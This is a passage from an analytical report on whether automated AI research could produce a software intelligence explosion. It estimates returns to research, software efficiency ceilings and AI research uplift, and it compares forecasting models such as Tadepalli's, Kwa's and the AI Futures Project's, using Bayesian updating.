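| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling | Gain before progress slows, r = 1.2 | Gain before progress slows, r = 2 | Peak speed relative to the start, r = 2 |
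|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 2 times |
| 11 | 70-fold | 300,000-fold | 3 times |
| 16 | 460-fold | 100 million-fold | 6 times |

If r is 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, progress never becomes more than about 20% faster than just after automation, even with the most distant ceiling. Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. A distant ceiling mainly keeps progress fast for longer. Better information about the ceiling is therefore most useful to a forecaster who already expects high returns to research.

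Forethought also ran a version that starts before full automation, when software is further from its limits. The distance to those limits rises to between 9 and 19 orders of magnitude, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. But this version also raises the central value of r from 1.2 to 1.7, so the greater distance accounts for only part of the increase in that chance.

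The central estimate of 1.2 also depends on the assumed ceiling. Before their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden had an r of 1.7. They assumed a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, so r would fall by 0.17 with each tenfold gain in efficiency, and they allowed for three such gains by 2030, which lowered r to about 1.2. If they had assumed a ceiling six orders of magnitude away, r would have been 0.85, below the threshold for acceleration, and with sixteen it would have been about 1.4.

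### Evidence from brains, physics and chips

The human brain is the best evidence that AI training could become much more efficient. If a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations by adulthood, it learns to do expert work with far less compute than developers are likely to use to train the first automated researchers. This suggests that AI training could become at least as efficient as the brain, but not how much more efficient it could get.

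Even the minimum room for improvement is uncertain, because the limit on software efficiency depends on the hardware. Forethought notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning methods together, whereas AI researchers in a software intelligence explosion would have to use existing chips. The estimate of lifetime learning also leaves out the computation evolution used to shape the brain a child starts with. But the genome can pass on only about a billion bits, so it can't contain most of what an adult knows.

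People learn from much less text than language models do, but not necessarily with less compute, since the brain may perform about 10^15 operations per second. Larger neural networks also tend to learn more from each example, so the brain's size may explain part of its advantage. The discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that people may also learn efficiently because they can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. Developers could give models both abilities without discovering how the brain learns.

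Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. This is good evidence that a general and efficient learning method is possible, but it does not show how hard one would be to find. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from much less data. If so, the record of improvements to current methods is weak evidence of how far the new ones could go.

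Physics sets a firmer limit for chips than for software. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and Forethought uses it to calculate that conventional chips could become about three million times more energy-efficient than they are today. That limit applies to the energy each operation uses, whereas the limit on software depends on how many operations a task requires. *Brain Efficiency*, which compares the brain with physical limits, also separates hardware efficiency from software efficiency and does not directly address software.

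Computer scientists have proved limits on how efficient some software can be. *GATE* notes that many standard algorithms match the theoretical minimum for how their running time grows with the size of the problem. But these proofs apply to precisely defined problems, and no one has a comparable proof for learning to do research.

*GATE* estimates a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to train an image-recognition system. Based on a mathematical result about how many parameters a model needs to fit data smoothly, it estimates that about 10^11 operations could be enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. One leading system used 4 × 10^21, about 40 billion times as many. But the estimate is based on only one training image for each of 1,000 categories. If a system needed 100 images per category, the required data and parameters would both rise 100-fold, so the minimum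 compute would be 10,000 times higher and the possible improvement would fall to about four million-fold.

Some components of efficiency have exact limits. Chip utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program uses, can't exceed 100%, so a training run at 40% utilization could become at most 2.5 times as fast by improving it. Engineers can measure utilization directly, but a 2.5-fold gain is less than half an order of magnitude, and Forethought's range spans ten orders of magnitude. Because gains from different components multiply, the total remains at least as uncertain as the least understood component, even if a few others have exact limits. In Forethought's list, the least understood component is the gain from more data, where the upper guess is 10,000 times the lower one.

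## What does partial automation of AI research already reveal?

AI systems already do part of AI research, so forecasters can begin to observe the feedback loop that takeoff models describe. If a new model makes a company's researchers more productive, the size of the gain reflects how well AI labor and compute work together at that company, even if nobody knows σ.

### Measuring the whole loop at once

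Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three steps and describe each with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

| Step in the loop | Elasticity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency | r, the returns to research | 1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI models | v, the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1% | 6.5 |
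| Capability raises research effort | u, the percentage rise in effort when capability rises by 1% | Almost no direct evidence |

With staff and compute fixed, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r · u · v > 1

This condition follows from the law of motion, in which the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort. When efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by v% and research effort by u · v%. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ · u · v%, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β%. Progress speeds up if λ · u · v is greater than β, or equivalently if (λ/β) · u · v is greater than 1.

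An analyst still has to take r from the historical record to use this condition. The condition also describes the loop at only one moment, because u would fall if compute became a bottleneck.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across existing models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a v of 6.5 on their scale. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both triple each year, so r is 1.

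When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they think AI multiplies their output by four. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9% per point:

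ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over those 16 points for the product to reach 1.

The result depends heavily on r, which in turn depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The table holds growth in research effort fixed at threefold a year.

| Annual gain in efficiency | r | Gain in effort needed per point | Strength of the loop if the actual gain is 9% |
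|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop would already sustain itself if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training. Using that rate probably overstates r, because it includes gains from data and post-training, and counts of research effort mostly miss the work behind those gains. But the conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself depends on which estimate of this uncertain rate is used.

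### How much does a fourfold uplift add to research?

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

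Even an accurate figure would describe only human labor, and research also needs compute for experiments. If labor's share of research effort is one-third and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 1, a fourfold gain in labor multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per point is then 3% instead of 9%, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

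Researchers disagree about this conversion. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about fivefold would be enough, and that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around eightfold. If the pace of progress scales as a power of uplift, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's, and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

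Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate u, using a company's spending. Existing estimates imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If the company divides its budget efficiently, u is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With a share of 10%, one more point would add 1.5–3% to research effort. Reaching the 15% threshold would take a share of about half if the 30% figure is right, and even a share of 100% would fall just short if the 15% figure is right.

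This method may underestimate u while companies are still adjusting to better models. The share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to coding inference rose 100-fold. If the share of spending grew as much, then by this method so did u, although the loop could still be weak because the share started so low. Growth like this can't last long, since a share that has reached 10% can rise only tenfold more.

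The loop has probably become stronger. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 11 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last five. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last five would be 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

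### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published results for several kinds of research work.

| Kind of work | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Writing code for Anthropic's main codebase | Claude wrote more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025 |
| Solving open-ended engineering problems | Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months |
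| Making a small training program run faster | The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold |
| Running a project on how weak models can supervise stronger ones | Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in performance; two researchers closed 23% in about a week |
| Choosing the next step where a researcher had taken a detour | Claude's suggestion was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025 |
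| Choosing the next step where a researcher had chosen well | Claude models' suggestions were better about 20% of the time |

Claude did best where people had set the goal and could check the result. Even there, the method the agents found in the supervision project did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The 64% result on choosing the next step is weaker evidence of AI's judgment than it appears, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, and a Claude model judged the answers.

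OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million over the same period. AI labor may therefore have become a noticeable part of the research budget, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices.

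Humans intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Adding agents' workdays to researchers' as if they were equivalent would therefore overstate the growth of research effort.

### A measured acceleration

Neither company's disclosures measure how much faster AI itself is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to do so using internal data, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including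 other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

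*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An analyst with only public data would have estimated a weaker acceleration.

These results let us extend the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model has scores rising with training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and efficiency at first grew threefold a year. Efficiency would have to grow about 8.5-fold a year for scores to rise 1.4 times as fast, and about 31-fold a year for them to rise 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast in the first case and 2.7 times as fast in the second. Efficiency here includes every gain that doesn't come from training compute, such as gains from better data.

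An analyst who also knew how much AI had added to research effort could estimate λ, which a record of steady growth can't provide. Ignoring the extra difficulty of finding ideas as progress speeds up,

λ = ln(speed-up of algorithmic progress) / ln(rise in research effort)

| Speed-up caused by AI | λ if AI raised effort 4-fold | λ if AI raised effort 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 0.41 | 1.2 |
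| 2.7 times | 0.72 | 2.2 |

The last column is hard to believe, because λ should be below 1. Uplift may have grown well beyond fourfold by October, AI labor may replace compute more easily than the one-third share implies, or METR may have attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. A very low λ looks even less likely, because if λ were 0.12, AI would have had to raise research effort more than 100-fold to produce even the smaller speed-up.

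The strength of the loop depends on β as well. Substituting the formula for λ into the loop condition gives

strength of the loop = v · ln(speed-up) / (β · points gained)

Suppose that Anthropic's best models gained 30 points while AI's contribution grew from almost nothing. The strength would be between 0.24 and 0.43 if β were 0.5, and between 1.2 and 2.2 if β were 0.1. A single year of acceleration provides little information about which β is right.

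### One acceleration, two explanations

Without an independent measure of uplift, low returns to research with high uplift can look exactly like high returns with low uplift. Suppose efficiency improved threefold a year before AI began to help, and the rate then settled at ninefold a year.

| | Low returns, high uplift | High returns, low uplift |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.7 | 2 |
| Annual growth of research effort before AI helped | 4.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
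| Additional annual growth from AI | 4.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Annual gain in efficiency, before and after | 3-fold, then 9-fold | 3-fold, then 9-fold |
| After full automation, if effort grows in proportion to efficiency | Progress slows down | Progress accelerates |

Measures of research effort are too rough to rule out either of two histories. In one, AI has already made researchers far more productive, but each doubling of effort produces less than one doubling of efficiency. In the other, AI has helped modestly and its effects would compound. Estimates of how fast effort has grown differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they use counts of papers or the inputs of a single company.

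Uplift is hard to measure because AI changes which work people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic presents the project as work that people would not otherwise have done, so it was probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Counting it as four years of output in one month, a 48-fold uplift, would therefore probably overstate Claude's effect.

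The choice of tasks can change the measured uplift several-fold. Suppose a researcher used to split a 160-hour month equally between writing code and planning experiments, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 88 hours, an uplift of 1.8. If the researcher still spends 80 hours on each, the month's output would have taken 880 hours without AI, an apparent uplift of 5.5. The first figure leaves out the value of the extra code, and the second is accurate only if all of that code is as valuable as the code the researcher used to write. Anthropic polled people about projects they would have worked on regardless, which avoids overvaluing the extra code but still leaves out whatever value it has.

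Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a personal analysis that others at METR disagree with, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than two for researchers, if the code is as good as before. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, eliminating coding time could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers found other uses for code, such as testing more ideas. One reader of the analysis objected that a company can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

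### Delays, compute and other causes

Better research takes time to produce better models, because developers have to combine new methods and then train a model for weeks or months. Suppose uplift doubles every six months and models reflect the research of six months earlier. When uplift reaches fourfold, the newest models reflect research done at twofold uplift. If progress is then twice as fast as it would be without uplift, an analyst who ignores the delay would compare that doubling with the fourfold uplift and estimate λ at 0.5 instead of 1. The analyst would also underestimate how much acceleration was still to come from research already done.

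The delay also limits how much AI could have accelerated progress. The faster progress METR measured began in October 2025, before the tools behind the fourfold estimate existed. Lorica notes that other factors probably contributed more than AI in late 2025.

A similar acceleration has happened before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes most of this earlier acceleration. But another change in training methods could have caused part of the new acceleration, and benchmark scores alone can't distinguish the effect of such a change from that of automated research.

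Compute for research has grown at the same time as the use of AI. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this rise correlates with greater use of its coding agent, but also that its available compute grew significantly. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how much each contributed, because more compute for experiments can speed up research even if the final training runs grow no faster than before.

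A comparison within one company could help if some teams received better AI tools but no more compute. Comparing heavy and light users would not be enough, since the people who use AI most may work on the projects where it is most useful.

### The tasks that remain

Data from partial automation come mainly from the tasks that AI could take over first. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into stages of research and found that every stage had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected AI to progress gradually from helping with programming to doing research by itself. They disagreed about what would follow.

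If the remaining tasks are essential, they limit the gain from automating everything else. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would speed up at most tenfold. Automating 99% would raise that limit to 100-fold. Human review became a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic when AI began to write more code.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to algorithms. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. While the improvement lasted, progress could accelerate enough to meet the loop condition, but it would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are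 easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

Anthropic argues that most progress comes from running experiments and fixing what breaks, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research even while people continued to choose its direction. But in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes, one of them the Transformer, explained most of the measured gain in efficiency.

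Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to choose research directions about as fast as it learned to write code and run experiments.

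## How far should each piece of evidence move a forecaster?

After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, some forecasters moved their predictions forward by a year or more. Whether they moved too far depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand and on how much they should trust the estimate. Bayes' rule combines the two. A forecaster's prior is the probability they give to a claim before seeing new evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, and the posterior is the probability they should give to the claim afterwards. In terms of odds,

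posterior odds = prior odds · (likelihood if the claim is true / likelihood if it is false)

Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged. A record of steady growth, for example, should not change a forecaster's beliefs about λ.

### A worked update

Since r can take any positive value, the prior is a curve instead of a single probability. Suppose a forecaster uses a bell curve for ln r, which treats doubling r and halving it as equally large changes, and takes the median r of 1.07 and the 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 from Tadepalli's simulations. The curve then has a standard deviation of 0.44 in ln r and gives a 56% chance that r exceeds 1.

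A new study then finds an r of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, so its result should usually fall within about 20% of the truth. The posterior is another bell curve. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the study's result, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation:

weight of the prior = 1/0.44² = 5.2

weight of the study = 1/0.2² = 25

posterior mean of ln r = (5.2 · ln 1.07 + 25 · ln 1.3) / 30.2 = 0.23

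This corresponds to an r of 1.26. The new standard deviation is 1/√30.2, or 0.18, and the chance that r exceeds 1 rises to about 90%. If the study had found 0.8 instead, the chance would have fallen to 17%.

This calculation assumes that the study has only random error, but studies of r may share a bias. For example, studies that leave out companies' work on better data could all overestimate r. Suppose that all studies of a certain kind share an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.4, which typically makes their estimates too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The squared errors then add up to 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, so the weight of one study falls from 25 to 5, and the study raises the chance that r exceeds 1 to only about 70%.

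| Number of studies, all finding r = 1.3 | Chance that r exceeds 1, no shared bias | Chance that r exceeds 1, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| One | 90% | 70% |
| Four | 99.5% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% |

Further studies with the same method average out the random error but not the bias, so their combined weight can never exceed 1/0.4², or 6.25. A second study that used a different method, with an independent bias of the same size, would raise the chance from 70% to 78%, and the forecaster would learn more from it than from any number of repeats of the first study.

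A bias of 0.4 on the log scale is realistic. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of r for language models, 1.89 and 0.96, differ by 0.68 on that scale, and two methods with independent biases of 0.4 would typically differ by about 0.57.

Studies of uplift show how such biases arise. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, but METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the effects are this large. METR also ran a trial in which developers did some of their work without AI, and this trial probably underestimates uplift. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who benefited most were probably missing from the results. Neither surveying more people nor running the trial for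 longer would correct these biases. Comparing the two studies helps more, because the true uplift probably lies between their estimates.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same data twice. The prior above already uses an estimate of software progress based on 231 language models, so a new paper that reanalyzed those models should get much less weight than its standard error alone would justify.

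### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model starts from the observation that AI can't yet do every research task, and that tasks depend on one another. Greater capability increases the share of tasks AI can do, while greater efficiency lets it accomplish more per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, either by using less compute or by producing better results. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

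The efficiency condition is the familiar one that r must exceed 1. The capability condition concerns the tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI labor, research effort could rise no higher than

maximum effort = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ here measures how easily one research task can replace another. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the tenfold limit from the previous section applies only if σ is 0. If σ is 0.61, the model's central value, the maximum is about 370 times what the researchers could achieve alone. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double this maximum.

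If only efficiency improves, the supply of AI labor grows, but the tasks people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must cover all of them, so total AI labor stays the same while new ideas become harder to find. The slower of the two improvements therefore determines the long-run result.

Both conditions can be written in terms of growth rates:

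returns to efficiency = g_A / g_R

returns to capability = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

The first formula is the usual one for r. The second is more complicated because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons, which grow at a rate g_h. Part of this growth comes from larger training runs, so only the share s that comes from better software counts. k is how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At its central value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

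| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, g_A | 0.92 a year | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort, g_R | 0.86 a year | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizons, g_h | 1.93 a year | 1.57–2.36 | Less than 1% |
| Share of that growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| How quickly work thins out with task length, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
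| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

The central values give returns to efficiency of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and returns to capability of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The capability condition looks fairly likely to hold, because returns to capability are still just under 1.4 if either k or σ alone is at the bottom of its range, and fall below 1 only if both are.

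The weakest input to the capability condition may be k. It comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the estimate to 0.52.

Time horizons may also exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's result, which depends only on how fast time horizons grow. But Naam finds the gap is widening, so real growth may be slower than the benchmarks suggest. Even so, with the other parameters at their central values, the capability condition would fail only if the doubling time rose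 from four months to 15.

### What the 49% means

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of the draws, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion, and other reasonable choices of distribution would change it. For example, the central value for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates: 1.17 a year from the prices of running AI models, 0.99 from pretraining, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, counting only improvements that work equally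 well at every scale. Leaving out the last estimate and scaling up the other weights would raise the returns to efficiency to 1.26 and the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%.

Disagreement among the four sources also has no effect on the width of the distribution, because Tadepalli set the width by averaging each source's own uncertainty. The estimate of 0.09 lies far below the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02, and a forecaster who fully trusted that estimate would put the returns to efficiency at only 0.1. Averaging the estimates hides a real dispute about whether improvements that depend on scale would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

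The model also leaves out experiment compute. Its only compute runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas can't stop an explosion in the model, which makes an explosion look more likely. Two other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely. AI never fully automates research in the model, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task.

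The finding about efficiency progress comes from a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average if one input became known exactly. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p · (1−p), which is largest at 50%. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of that variance, leaving about as much as in a forecast of 84% or 16%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.

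These percentages should help researchers decide what to measure, but they depend on what the model includes. Learning σ appears to be worth only 2%, though this σ describes substitution between research tasks. The model omits the σ for substitution between labor and experiment compute, so the analysis can't estimate the value of learning it. The 45% is the value of knowing the true rate, and another study with the same bias as earlier ones would provide much less.

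### Thirty-three parameters or eight

Modelling more of the research process avoids such omissions but creates more unknowns. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), simulates how AI automates coding and then acquires research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. It includes experiment compute and allows the stock of chips to grow. Data support only some of its parameters, and the modellers call the rest "intuitive guesses".

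In this model, the closest equivalent to r > 1 is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes AI's contribution to research double faster each time. With the central parameter values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so no singularity occurs, but one occurs in 38% of the simulations. Whether one occurs depends on how quickly AI's taste improves, how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

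Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and built an alternative with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. One of his objections was that the date of full coding automation could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

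| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Left out |
| Extent of automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100% of research but never reaches it |
| Substitution between labor and compute | σ of about 0.87 | σ of 1 |
| Can software progress speed up without limit? | Yes, in some simulations | No |

The model is easier to check because it has fewer parameters, but Kwa also chose their values from other models and conversations, and calls them "basically educated guesses". The larger difference, in the last row, is that Kwa deliberately left out the mechanisms that could make progress grow faster than exponentially while its inputs grow exponentially. The model therefore gives such growth a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. A forecaster who saw signs of such growth would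 have to change the model, because no choice of parameters could reproduce it.

Kwa's model is meant to predict when automation will happen, and for that purpose the omission may do little harm. But conclusions about dates don't always apply to takeoff. Labor's share of research effort, for example, hardly affects the date of 99% automation, because both compute and AI labor grow quickly before then. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would be fixed, and a labor share of one-third could cut r to a third of its value.

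Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026 but considers this infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. Every model of automated research has the same problem. Forecasters can check the parts of these models that describe ordinary growth against a long record, but they have only about a year of data on the feedback loop.

### What moved forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, and these updates show which evidence mattered to the people running the model. The updates refer to two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

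| Update | Main new evidence | Change in dates | Change in takeoff parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Faster growth of time horizons | Automated coder about 1.5 years earlier | Minor |
| August | Estimates of uplift, AI companies' revenue and tests of research taste | Slightly earlier | Small changes in both directions |
| November | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher now likely in 2027 | No firm conclusion about which assumptions were wrong |

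AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change in its forecasts mainly to new time-horizon data. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date moved partly because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

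The same model surprised Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative, without taking the 12-hour figure literally.

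Such evidence can justify a large change in a forecaster's dates but little change in their view of takeoff. In Tadepalli's model, faster growth of time horizons supports the capability condition, which probably holds anyway, but not the efficiency condition.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the takeoff side of the model by accounting for the time companies need to train a new model before they can use improved software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from an evaluation of research taste supported faster takeoffs, and Lifland raised the estimated rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. Kokotajlo did not change his estimates in response because they were already about as high or higher.

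The AI Futures Project had three ways to predict the date of an automated coder: time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, became somewhat more confident because they seemed to agree independently. But Kokotajlo had chosen the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate research groups had produced the three predictions.

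Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

They kept the model and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the new estimate. This applies Bayes' rule by computer, since the surviving histories come from the parameter values that best predicted the observation. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

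Filtering works well if the original distributions included the right parameter values. If the structure of the model is wrong, filtering only selects the least inaccurate histories. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations, but their analysis was preliminary and they could not say with confidence which assumptions had failed. Their forecasts combined the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

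### Disagreement that survives more data

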